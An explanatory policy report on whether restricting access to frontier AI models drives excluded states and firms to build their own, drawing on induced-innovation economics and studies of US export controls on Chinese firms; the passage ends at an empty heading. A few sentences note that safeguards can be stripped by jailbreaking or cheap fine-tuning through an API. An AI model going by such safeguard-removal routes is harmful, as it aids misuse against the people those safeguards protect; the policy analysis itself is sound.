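# Does restricting access to frontier AI models lead excluded actors to build their own with weaker safety norms?

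## What the claim says and what counts as restricting access

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, come from a small number of companies in the United States and China. Those companies and their governments increasingly decide who else may use the models, and they usually cite danger as the reason. For example, a model that finds security holes for a bank's defenders will also find them for a thief. Critics reply that restricting access can increase the danger, because an excluded actor (a state, company or group that would use a model if a restriction did not prevent it) may train its own model outside the testing and oversight that bind the leading developers.

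The argument has mattered in practice since June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, to switch off its two most capable models worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, conclude that access to a frontier model is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, even from allies. Whether those who lose access then build something less safe is a separate question and harder to establish.

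A person or firm can get access to a model in two ways. The more common way is through an API, an interface that lets customers send requests to a model running on the provider's computers. The provider can log a request, refuse it or close the customer's account. The other way is to obtain the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model without the developer. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download, run and modify the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can recall such a model once it is released, and that users can get around its safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on their own examples) or jailbreaking it (wording requests so that the safeguards fail).

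An access restriction is any company or government measure that stops some actors from using a model or obtaining its weights. Five kinds are in use, and they differ considerably in how much access they remove.

### From delay to export control

Delay is the mildest form of restriction. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 as a preview for around 20 companies, each with government approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said the government had requested the limited preview. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within the US Commerce Department, tested the model, and the administration then lifted the limits, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) gave the general launch date as the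 following day, 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Companies also choose to delay models themselves, as OpenAI did in September with GPT-6.1 Astra (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026). Excluded actors would be unlikely to start a training programme because of a two-week wait, though they might see an open-ended delay differently.

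The leading American models normally have closed weights, and many of their customers would not consider this a restriction. They can ask the model any permitted question, but they cannot run it on their own machines or count on having it next year. These limits matter little to a marketing firm, but they leave a defence ministry that is not allowed to send its data abroad with almost no access.

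Vetted-customer programmes reserve certain abilities for approved users. Anthropic, for example, sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is on general sale, with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas such as cyberattack and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer such limits. Only vetted organisations may use it, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. This is conditional access, meaning access granted in return for accepting safety, security or monitoring terms. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that OpenAI runs a similar scheme for its cyber-capable models. Firms outside these programmes lose only a small part of what the model can do, so they would have only a small gap to fill by building their own.

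Regional blocks shut out whole countries. RTÉ reported that in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from unsupported regions, wherever those companies operate. Anthropic aimed to curb Chinese military and intelligence use of its AI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China. Some people in China still reach ChatGPT and Claude through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, RTÉ notes.

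Export controls on models are law, so a company cannot waive them for a good customer. The United States wrote its first in January 2025, covering the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, and its main obligations never took effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) records its formal removal in November 2026. The June 2026 order had already gone further by requiring a licence before any foreign person could use a running model, even if no weights were transferred. China's draft controls of October 2026 do not go that far. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they cover the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but exempt access through APIs, websites and apps.

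Controls on chips restrict the means of building a model, whereas the measures above restrict the use of a model that already exists. A US rule of November 2026 on "remote access" also restricts the means of building. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, explains that the phrase refers to renting advanced chips in data centres in third countries. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also separates the two kinds of measure, and recommends that governments supplement hardware controls with limits on who may query a model and at what scale. A company may be subject to chip controls but still use a frontier model, or lack an API account but still buy chips. China's developers face both kinds of barrier, which makes it hard to say which of them prompted any given response.

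### The claim as four links

The critics' claim runs together several statements that can be true or false separately:

1. Motive: denial raises the excluded actor's motive to build a model.
2. Capacity: the excluded actor can build one.
3. Norms: the result has weaker safety norms because its maker was excluded.
4. Total risk: overall danger rises, even after subtracting whatever harm the restriction prevented.

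The claim holds only if every link holds. Someone who gives each of the four links a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole claim about a 24% chance. Each link also needs a counterfactual, an account of what the excluded actor would have done if access had stayed open.

It is hard to test whether restricted access motivated a company to build its own model. RTÉ reports that the absence of OpenAI's products from China spurred the growth of models from Alibaba and Baidu. That may be right, but *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes how China requires every public-facing AI service to pass a security assessment before deployment. OpenAI might therefore have failed to enter the market even if it had wanted to, and the home market was worth pursuing anyway. AsiaOne reports a different motive, that the cyberattack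 abilities of models like Anthropic's Mythos prompted Chinese companies to seek their own versions. Seeing what a rival's model can do is a reason to build one whether or not a company has access to it. But Mythos was also closed to most users, so it is hard to separate the effect of its abilities from the effect of the restriction.

The claim fails for most of the world because most actors lack the capacity to build frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading-edge models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and say that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. Restricting access can also reduce capacity directly, because a developer that loses its API account loses an easy route to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A restriction may therefore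 make excluded actors more motivated to build their own models but less able to do so.

Independent development here means training one's own model, which costs far more than adapting someone else's open-weight model. Just Security expects most governments, universities and start-ups to adapt existing models because they will never have the resources to build frontier models from scratch. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think, both built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, to argue that denying access drives users towards Chinese technology. At most, these examples show users changing suppliers, and neither has produced a new frontier developer.

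A state can also have sovereign AI, meaning AI that it controls and no foreign supplier can switch off, without developing its own models. Woodward and Rogoyski think states with little existing capability can realistically gain control over how models run and who governs them, but cannot train models at the leaders' pace. Adopting existing models may still raise risk by giving more actors models whose safeguards can be removed. That is a separate argument, though, and evidence for it should not also count as evidence that excluded actors build their own.

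In the third link, "safety norms" means a developer's practices in four areas that outsiders can at least partly observe: testing before release, safeguards against misuse, published risk policies and openness to outside evaluators. CAISI's tests of GPT-5.6 are an example of outside evaluation, and the limits on Fable 5.2 are safeguards. A developer can be strong in one area and weak in another, as a secret state laboratory would be if it tested its models exhaustively but published nothing.

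That link holds only if exclusion causes the weaker norms. A developer may instead have poor norms because it is rushed or short of money. Its norms may also be better than critics assume. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 Chinese models had completed the official filing by the end of 2025, though a review that includes content controls does not prove that the models were tested for dangerous capabilities. The effect of continued access would also differ between actors. A firm that would have stayed a customer would have had no model of its own to make safe, and would have worked under the provider's safeguards. For a firm that was going to build its own model regardless, the claim has to be that continued access would have improved its safety practices.

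Total risk can fall even if the other three links hold. The excluded actor's model may be less safe but also much weaker, or arrive years late, while the restriction keeps a stronger model from people who would misuse it. Only the danger that the restriction adds should count against it, which excludes any model the actor would have built anyway to the same safety standard.

### Displaced risk and bought time

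Critics of restriction tend to picture the excluded actors as governments and firms that want a dependable supply of models, while defenders picture them as attackers.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access "without governed alternatives" may displace risk instead of reducing it. Governed alternatives are supervised routes to similar capability, such as monitored cloud services with subsidised access. Without them, he expects more informal, unsupervised use, deeper dependence on foreign clouds and a shift towards providers outside Western rules, which would move activity from places where auditors can see some of it to places where they can see very little. He adds that safety training can be removed even when the weights are closed, by fine-tuning through an API, and cites an experiment that needed ten examples and less than $0.20. Some of his evidence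 bears only indirectly on his thesis. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools, but this concerns employees evading an employer's ban, not a supplier's refusal. None of the three consequences he expects is independent development, and he agrees that most countries cannot train frontier models. Risk could therefore move as he describes even if the claim about building is false. He also accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and argues only that displacement may offset the gain. Tech Policy Press comes closer to the building claim, warning that allies who find American policy unpredictable may begin to pursue other ways of developing AI.

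One argument for restricting access is that defenders who get a capable model before attackers do have time to repair their systems. Axios reported that in Anthropic's tests Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit, a working attack, for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the US administration believed staggering the launch would let intelligence agencies identify threats before malicious actors and hostile governments had the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes a general rule that access should narrow as capability, autonomy and potential for harm grow, while systems that pose little risk should stay widely available. Restricting access first also keeps options open, since a provider can widen API access later,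 whereas developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as Khawam (2026) stresses in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The argument can hold even if some users go elsewhere, provided that the models they find there are less capable, as they were in July 2026. British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, on 41 recent flaws in V8, a browser component. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it achieved the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing, on none of them, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged twenty. They also judge that the gap on cyber tasks is narrowing, which limits how much time a restriction can give defenders.

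## When being denied access makes building worthwhile

The first step in the critics' argument is that denial raises the motive to build. This is an example of induced innovation, in which a change in the price or availability of an input leads to invention. The economist John Hicks described the idea in *The Theory of Wages* (1932), writing that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention", especially invention that saves on whichever input has become more expensive. A ban on using a frontier model is like a very steep price rise, since the excluded actor cannot buy access at any price. By Hicks's reasoning, that actor should look for ways to need foreign models less, such as training its own.

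Economists took decades to turn this idea into a workable model. Acemoglu (2014), in *Localized and Biased Technologies*, recounts that in the models of the 1960s, firms chose technologies to cut current costs as fast as possible, an odd goal for a firm that cares about long-run profits. Assuming that firms maximise long-run profits did not work either, because a firm that can expand its inputs and improve its technology at the same time faces increasing returns, and the equations then have no sensible solution. In later models, known as models of directed technical change, specialist firms invent new technologies and earn monopoly profits on them, so they work on whichever technology they expect to be most profitable.

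### When scarcity directs research towards an input

*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes two forces that determine where those profits lie. The price effect favours scarce inputs, because goods that need them sell for more, so an invention that improves a scarce input earns more per unit. The market-size effect favours abundant inputs, because an invention that works with a common input has more buyers. Which force is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily users replace one input with another. If the elasticity is 2, a 1% rise in one input's relative price reduces its use relative to the other by about 2%.

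Suppose that a country's firms rely on access to foreign AI models (A) and on AI built at home (H). Let R be the profit from inventions that make foreign access more productive, divided by the profit from inventions that make home-built AI more productive. At a given state of technology, R is proportional to

(A/H)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is below 1, a fall in A raises R, and research moves towards the scarce input. If σ is above 1, a fall in A lowers R, and research moves away from it. At exactly 1 the two effects cancel out.

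Suppose a restriction halves foreign access. This induces innovation whether σ is 0.5 or 2, but the innovation produces a rival model only in the second case. With σ at 0.5, R doubles, so inventors concentrate on getting more out of the access that remains, perhaps with software that sends fewer requests to the foreign model. With σ at 2, R falls by about 29%, so inventors turn to the home-built alternative.

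The critics' claim is therefore strongest where users regard domestic and foreign models as good substitutes. That seems plausible for translating documents or answering customers' emails, but less plausible for finding unknown security flaws, where a weaker model may find nothing useful. The formula also fits partial restrictions better than complete ones. After a total ban, the excluded actor has no access left to make the most of, so it has to build a model, adapt an open-weight one or go without.

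### Building as insurance

A government or company cannot train a frontier model by small degrees. It has to commit a large sum, often before it knows whether it will lose access. Suppose that access to foreign frontier models over the next five years is worth V to it, after fees. Its own model would provide a share q of that value and would cost F to build. The actor thinks its supplier will cut access for the whole period with probability p. While access lasts, it has no use for its own inferior model, so building serves only as insurance. The expected benefit is pqV, and building pays if

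pqV > F

If V is $10 billion, q is 0.8 and F is $2 billion, the actor's own model would be worth $8 billion after a cut-off, so building is worthwhile once the chance of a cut-off exceeds 2/8, or 25%. The threat of denial can therefore be enough, even if the actor hasn't lost access to anything. These figures are illustrative, and real training costs may be very different.

A modest annual risk can add up to that much. If the value of access is spread evenly over the five years, a 10% chance at the start of each year of losing access for good costs the actor about 26% of V on average. A short interruption, though, does little damage in itself. Anthropic restored international access to Claude Fable 5, the more widely used of the two models it switched off in June 2026, after 19 days. Losing access for that long, about 1% of a five-year period, would cost about $100 million in this example,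 which would not justify spending $2 billion to prevent it. But if the episode raised an actor's estimate of the risk of a lasting cut-off from 5% to 30%, that actor would now find building worthwhile.

The 25% threshold assumes that the actor must build in advance or not at all. Suppose instead that it could start after a cut-off and finish halfway through the period. It would spend $2 billion to get $4 billion of value, and it would spend nothing if the cut-off never came. Waiting is then better unless p exceeds about 33%. A longer build time strengthens the case for starting early.

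A free open-weight model changes the result much more. Suppose it provides 0.6 of the value of frontier access. The actor could use it after a cut-off, so its own model would add only the difference in quality. The expected benefit of building falls to p(0.8 − 0.6)V, or $2 billion multiplied by p. Even if a cut-off were certain, the benefit would only equal the cost of building. Open alternatives therefore weaken the motive to build, or remove it if they are good enough. A government that restricted open-weight models as well as closed ones would strengthen the excluded actors' motive to build.

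However, the open alternative may not stay good. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that states using Chinese open-weight models as insurance against American restrictions are vulnerable if China restricts later releases. The models already released would then fall further behind the frontier. If the open model's average value over the period dropped to 0.3, building would be worthwhile once p exceeded 40%.

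Most actors also have reasons to build that do not depend on a cut-off, such as export sales or prestige. If those benefits are worth $1 billion, the chance of a cut-off needed to make building worthwhile falls from 25% to 12.5%. With the 0.6-quality open model available, building would be worthwhile above a 50% chance, whereas without those benefits it never would be. If the benefits are worth more than $2 billion, the actor will build even if it trusts its supplier completely, so a restriction cannot have caused it to build. Denial changes the decision only for actors whose other benefits fall somewhat short of the cost, and there are fewer of these than there are actors that lose access and later build something.

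### Why cheap access deters builders

If users expect access to last, the insurance motive disappears. Cheap foreign access also takes customers away from home developers, who need them to cover the fixed cost of training. And a country whose firms only rent foreign models will get better at using them without necessarily learning much about training one. This fits a 1969 argument by the economists Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz, summarised by Acemoglu, that technical progress tends to improve the techniques already in use, and perhaps some similar ones, but not techniques in general.

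Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, explain why a dominant supplier might deliberately encourage this dependence. They model a "hegemon", a country that can threaten to withhold an input others rely on. Other countries first choose their industrial policies. Each foreign firm can then either keep access by meeting the hegemon's demands, which may include payments, trade restrictions or political concessions, or refuse and lose the input. A firm complies as long as doing so costs less than losing access, so the hegemon's power is the gap between what the firm earns with the input and without it.

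The hegemon can widen that gap by making its own input cheaper, or by getting foreign firms to use less of their home alternative. Clayton and colleagues make this argument about financial services such as payment systems, where a home system becomes more productive as more domestic firms use it. Each firm that moves to the hegemon's system makes the home system slightly worse for the firms that stay. Frontier AI shares this feature at least in part, since a developer with more customers has lower training costs per customer.

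Other governments anticipate the hegemon's demands. In the simplest version of the model, the hegemon takes all the gains from using its input, so each country is no better off than if it had used its home alternative. A government therefore loses nothing by blocking the foreign input and subsidising the home one, which makes the home one more productive. When every government does this, the world economy fragments and every country ends up worse off than it would have been without a hegemon. Clayton and colleagues call this complete break an extreme outcome. In their more general model, countries only tend to move away from the hegemon's input.

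In this model the firms accept the hegemon's terms, so the hegemon never has to carry out its threat. Governments still protect themselves, and they have to do so early because, by assumption, a country that has lost access cannot build a financial system in time. This supports the build-or-buy example's conclusion that countries may build without ever having been cut off.

The model differs from current AI restrictions in two important ways. First, governments and companies usually restrict frontier models to keep dangerous abilities from attackers, and may have no demand that an excluded actor could meet to regain access. Second, the model has a single hegemon, while both the United States and China produce leading AI models. A firm excluded by one may be able to turn to the other, which reduces the need to build at home.

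A country may also get most of the protection it wants without matching the leaders. Clayton and colleagues find that a hegemon's power rises disproportionately as its share of an input approaches 100%. They assume a constant elasticity of substitution between suppliers. If that elasticity is 3, losing suppliers that account for 95% of spending on an input makes it about 4.5 times as expensive, while losing suppliers that account for 85% makes it about 2.6 times as expensive. A home model that covers essential needs could therefore be worth having as insurance even if it stayed well behind the frontier.

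### Why promises of access are hard to believe

The supplier could try to reassure its customers. Clayton and colleagues show that a hegemon gains by committing to take only a small share of what foreign firms earn with its input. Other countries then keep using the input, and both sides do better than if they separated completely. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) interprets the multilateral institutions that the United States built after the Second World War as a way of making this kind of commitment.

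But a supplier that promises open access may still be tempted to break its promise. It has the most reason to make the promise while its customers have alternatives, and the most leverage over them once those alternatives have declined. Woodward and Rogoyski think the problem is worse for AI than for satellite navigation, where allies of the United States paid for their own system. Frontier models belong to private firms with legal obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home governments. A company may sincerely intend to keep serving a foreign customer and still have to stop when its government orders it to. The customer therefore has to judge the intentions of future governments as well as the company's.

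*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines which governments can give such orders. Farrell and Newman argue that global economic networks tend to develop a few highly connected hubs, and that a state with authority over a hub can use it against other states by cutting them off (the chokepoint effect) or collecting information from the traffic (the panopticon effect). The state needs both legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let it use that authority. They find that the United States, acting with its allies, could do both in financial messaging. On the internet, it could collect information but lacked the institutions to order other states cut off.

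Woodward and Rogoyski apply this analysis to frontier AI, where the hub is a handful of products and the cloud systems that run them. They note that American law had not generally treated foreigners' remote use of US software services as an export. In that respect, AI looked more like Farrell and Newman's internet case until the June 2026 order moved it closer to their financial case. The order gave users who had thought a cut-off legally unlikely good reason to raise their estimate of p.

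The panopticon effect also gives some actors a reason to build their own model even if they are certain that the provider will never cut them off. A foreign intelligence agency, for example, may be unwilling to send questions that the provider can log. Access is then worth less to the agency than V, while a private model keeps its full value.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, political scientists in an older tradition, dispute Farrell and Newman's theory, arguing that networks can have several hubs and that imbalances shrink over time as others fill the gaps. Farrell and Newman reply that the imbalances last. The disagreement affects how large a response to expect. If several countries offer comparable models, a user who distrusts one supplier can hold accounts with two others at little cost. If the frontier stays concentrated, that user has fewer alternatives, and building a model becomes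 more attractive.

### What excluded builders lose

Denial also takes away things that a builder needs. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2010) gives a general account of when that loss should matter more than the motive to build. The historian H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that scarce labour led nineteenth-century American manufacturers to mechanise faster than British ones. Acemoglu shows that scarcity has this effect only if new technology lowers the marginal product of labour (the extra output from one more worker), as a machine that takes over workers' tasks may do. If new technology raises the marginal product, as it does in most standard models of economic growth, scarce labour discourages invention.

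A foreign frontier model can be either kind of input. A bank that uses one to answer customers' questions could replace it with a home-built model. For a laboratory training its own model, the foreign one is also a tool, which its engineers can use to write code and, if the provider does not stop them, for distillation. A cut-off may bring the laboratory new customers but make its own work slower and more expensive. If foreign researchers also stop collaborating with it or publishing their methods, it loses knowledge it cannot easily replace.

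There is some evidence that access to knowledge matters more for innovation than demand does. *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change* (Hötte, 2023) traced flows of goods and patent citations among 307 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012. Industries produced more patents when the industries whose patents they cited innovated more. The results did not support the idea that growing demand drives innovation. If AI development works the same way, an excluded laboratory would lose more from missing knowledge than it would gain from a protected home market. This is only weak evidence about denial, because the study covers one country, measures innovation largely by patents, and does not examine what happens when a supplier suddenly withholds a technology.

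In the build-or-buy example, losing tools lowers q and raises F. Suppose it cuts q from 0.8 to 0.5 and doubles F to $4 billion. An actor that had certainly lost access and had no other option would still build, because its model would be worth $5 billion, more than F. If it could use the open-weight model of quality 0.6, it would not build, because its own model would be worse than the free one.

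Cutting off access strengthens the motive to build more than threatening to do so, but it also takes away the foreign tools a builder could use. A supplier that keeps threatening its customers while still serving them might therefore cause more building than one that cuts them off without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski also expect repeated coercion to speed up the search for alternatives.

### Telling the two forces apart

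A count of new models from excluded countries would not separate the motive to build from the loss of inputs, because both forces affect it. An actor might double its spending on AI and produce no more than before, in which case the count would hide a strong motive and a large loss. Researchers need to measure effort and results separately, and to look at firms in different positions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, do much of this for Chinese firms after a 2007 US export rule, with data on imports, research spending, inventors, patents and domestic suppliers. For frontier AI, the most useful observations would be these:

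| What to observe | If the motive to build is stronger | If the loss of inputs is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending and hiring | Both rise, possibly before any cut-off | Both stay flat or fall after a cut-off |
| Results for a given amount of spending | Little change | A clear fall after a cut-off |
| Home developers that had used the foreign model as a tool | They expand to serve new customers | They fall behind developers that had not used it |
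| Places with good open-weight alternatives | Less independent development than elsewhere | A smaller slowdown than elsewhere |
| What happens when reliable access returns | Some building projects shrink or stop | Home developers make faster progress |

The timing of spending is especially informative. If an actor starts building after a threat to its access but before losing it, the loss of tools cannot explain the decision, although a rival's new model or a general investment boom still might. To rule those out, researchers would need to compare actors that faced a restriction with similar ones that kept secure access over the same period. The last row is the hardest to use, because an actor that has already paid for chips and staff may keep building even if its original motive has gone.

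## What export controls did to innovation in the countries they targeted

Most of the statistical evidence on whether denying access to technology spurs innovation comes from US export controls on Chinese firms, and it conflicts. In two of the studies below, the affected firms filed 28% and 41% more patent applications than they otherwise would have, while in another they filed about 10% fewer. Much of the conflict probably arises because the firms lost access to different things and the researchers measured innovation in different ways.

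### The 2007 China Rule

In June 2007 the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Under the new China Rule, American exporters needed a licence to sell certain products to China if they knew, or should have known, that the buyer would put them to military use. Many exporters could not tell which Chinese companies had military ties, so they avoided any sale that might break the law.

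Liu and colleagues found a comparison group in the products that were dropped while the rule was being drafted. The first draft, from July 2006, covered 77 groups of products. After a public consultation, officials reviewed how useful each product was to the military, how much of it the United States exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere. They dropped 18 groups and kept 59. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese firms that had imported products in any of the 59 controlled groups before 2007 with firms that had imported only products in the dropped groups, about 10,000 firms in all.

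Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the changes in two groups rather than their levels. Suppose average research spending rises from 10 to 18 at the firms affected by a rule and from 10 to 13 at the comparison firms. The comparison firms' increase of 3 is used to estimate how much spending at the affected firms would have risen without the rule, so the rule's estimated effect is the remaining 5. The method works only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the rule.

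The value of the controlled goods that the affected firms imported from the United States fell by 89.5%. Other foreign sellers made up only part of the loss, and the firms' total imports of those goods fell by 55.4%. Over the same period, their spending on research and development (R&D) rose by 49.1%, their patent applications by 41.3% and their number of active inventors by 30.4%. Patenting rose soon after the rule and was still higher in 2013, when the data end.

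Only some of this research seems to have aimed at replacing the missing goods. Patent applications in technologies related to the controlled products rose by 65.1%, but from a very low base, and most of the additional patents were in other technologies. Many importers may have redesigned their products or moved into new ones.

Chinese firms that made the controlled goods themselves responded more narrowly. Before 2007, about 2% of them applied for a related patent in a typical year. The rule raised that share by 4.4 percentage points, and the number of related applications more than quadrupled. Their R&D spending and other patenting did not change significantly, so they may have redirected existing research towards the products that China could no longer easily import.

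### Weak points in the comparison

The parallel-trends assumption looks reasonable for the years researchers can check, because R&D and patenting followed similar trends in both groups of importers before 2007. But officials did not choose the 18 dropped product groups at random. They gave most weight to military usefulness, so the controlled goods may have come from industries that were about to grow faster or get more support from the Chinese government.

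Liu and colleagues tried to deal with this by matching each affected firm with an unaffected one of very similar size, productivity, past research and growth. The increase in patenting remained, but the increase in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant, so the 49.1% estimate for R&D spending deserves less confidence than the 41.3% estimate for patenting. They also adjusted for tariffs, state ownership and competition within each industry, but not for subsidies for particular products, so the estimates could still include the effect of Chinese industrial policy.

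The measured effect on suppliers may also be too large. Tax records of who sold to whom begin only in 2014, so Liu and colleagues had to assume that the same firms had been suppliers before 2007. A company that invented a substitute in 2009 and won an affected importer as a customer in 2012 would count as a supplier that the rule had spurred to innovate, although it might have become a supplier because it had innovated.

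### Sanctions on named companies

The Entity List is a harsher measure because it targets companies instead of products. Once the Commerce Department adds a foreign company, American exporters need a licence to send it virtually any US technology, and for most Chinese companies officials refuse by default. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, count 1,097 Chinese entries on the list.

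*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank study, found that these sanctions reduced innovation. The researchers identified 182 sanctioned firms in a global patent database and compared those sanctioned between 2013 and 2019 with firms in the same sectors that had similar patent records. Sanctions cut patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% when patents were weighted for quality by how often later patents cited them.

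The decline came entirely from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. After the sanctions, these firms collaborated less with Americans and with inventors in advanced Asian economies. They worked more with Europeans, but evidently not enough to make up the loss. Sanctioned firms without American collaborators patented more, apparently because more of them filed something in a given year. Among those already filing, the number of applications did not change significantly.

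*Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, by Liu, Ruan and Zheng, found that innovation rose at sanctioned firms in general, as well as at their Chinese suppliers and at competitors that imported the same American goods. The study covered 46 sanctioned companies with shares traded in mainland China, 126 suppliers and 413 competitors. State-owned firms led the increase among suppliers and competitors. Investors seem to have expected the Chinese suppliers to gain business. Around the announcement of sanctions, those suppliers' shares rose by 3.48% relative to what market movements would predict, while the shares of American suppliers fell by 2.93%.

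*Trading Quality for Quantity?* (2025) reports that patenting increased but quality declined. Among 2,891 publicly traded Chinese manufacturers, those under sanctions filed about 28% more applications for invention patents, the type that examiners review most strictly. But the share of applications that examiners approved within 18 months fell by 3.6 to 3.9 percentage points, a large drop compared with the average of about 9% for all firms. Quick approval is a rough measure of quality, because Chinese examiners also give priority to industries that the government favours. The decline was mostly in state-owned firms and in technologies outside those industries.

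Patent applications can rise without any increase in research. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, compared sanctioned manufacturing and information technology firms with similar unsanctioned ones between 2015 and 2022, and found no significant change in R&D spending. They think earlier studies may have reported an increase because those studies measured R&D as a share of a firm's total assets, which rises when assets shrink even if spending stays the same. Sanctioned firms' assets did fall by about 6%, although the fall was not significant under a different statistical method. Hayakawa and Yang could follow firms only for the first year or two, so they may have missed slower responses.

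Sanctions also seriously damaged many firms. Albertson and colleagues studied 149 sanctioned firms, privately held and publicly traded, and found that revenue fell by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36% compared with similar firms. Solvency did not change significantly. However, the sample included only firms with at least three years of accounts after the sanctions began, so it leaves out any that closed quickly. The study did not measure research, but a company that loses more than half its expected revenue will struggle to pay for more research without outside help.

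### Why the results differ

The effect of export controls on innovation seems to depend heavily on what a firm loses. The China Rule mainly took away particular goods, and the affected importers' sales fell by only 3.4%. These importers had a reason to innovate and still had the money and people to do it. An Entity List sanction also disrupts a company's access to technology and its working relationships, and it may drive away customers who think the company has become risky to deal with. Cao and colleagues' result for firms without American collaborators is fairly close to what Liu and colleagues found for importers. The large disagreement between the two studies concerns firms whose research had depended on people in the United States.

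The effects also depended on firms' existing ability. In the World Bank study, the firms with the largest stocks of good patents in their industries lost less than other sanctioned firms, as did firms in sectors where China was already close to the United States. After the China Rule, importers responded whether or not they had done R&D before, but those with earlier patents increased their patenting more. Export controls therefore seem most likely to produce innovation in firms that were already capable of it. These firms are also the most likely to have innovated anyway, so studies of them especially need a good comparison group.

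Part of the disagreement arises because Liu and colleagues counted utility patents, which face less demanding examination, while Cao and colleagues excluded them. This cannot explain the whole gap, because the number of invention patents eventually granted also rose after the China Rule. Patent counts are also an uncertain guide to Chinese technology. Firms may file weak applications to qualify for subsidies, and *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation* (Boeing, Brandt and colleagues, 2025) concludes that Chinese patenting has become narrower and less innovative over time. A 28% rise in applications combined with a fall in quick approvals could mean little or no additional progress.

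Subsidies are the hardest factor to separate out. Hayakawa and Yang found that government subsidies to sanctioned firms rose by about 23%, but only in the first year and mainly for firms under the stricter licensing policy. Any research this money funded is an effect of the sanctions only if the Chinese government would not have paid it anyway under an existing industrial policy. Even then, the effect came through the state rather than the firms' own incentives. Firms with larger subsidies were also more likely to be sanctioned, so simply comparing sanctioned and unsanctioned firms is misleading.

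R&D spending at Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, grew more slowly after the United States put the company on the Entity List in 2019. It rose by about 19% a year between 2015 and 2018, then by about 12% a year between 2018 and 2022, from 101.5 billion yuan to 161.5 billion. The spending figures alone are not enough to determine whether sanctions caused the slowdown by cutting Huawei's sales or prevented an even sharper one.

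### Two cotton shocks

Historical cases let economists study longer periods. Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, used the Napoleonic Wars of 1803 to 1815, which disrupted British trade with some parts of the French Empire more than others. Regions that were better protected from British trade expanded mechanised cotton spinning more. They kept their lead in spinning after the wars and had higher industrial output per person into the second half of the nineteenth century, though not later. An earlier version of the study, Juhász (2014), adds that France and Belgium still had larger cotton spinning industries in 1850 than continental countries that had lacked this protection. This suggests that the industry would not have grown at the same pace everywhere anyway.

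The French case supports the idea that a temporary interruption can create a lasting industry. It is a weaker test of whether denial leads to invention, because French spinners were adopting a technology that already existed, and they benefited because British competitors could not easily reach their customers. A closer AI equivalent would be a country whose developers already know roughly how to train a good model and gain customers after a foreign provider leaves.

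During the American Civil War, British mills lost much of their cotton from the American South and turned to Indian cotton, which was of lower quality and harder to process. The economist W. Walker Hanlon found in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (2015) that British inventors responded with machinery suited to the Indian fibre. The equivalent in AI would be adapting an open-weight model, as the best available substitute, rather than training a new one.

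Export restrictions can also spur innovation far beyond the country a supplier meant to pressure. Liu and colleagues cite research by Laura Alfaro and others on China's 2010 cuts to its export quotas for rare earths, a group of metals important in electronics. The cuts encouraged alternative supply and more innovation worldwide in the industries that used those metals.

### What carries over to AI models

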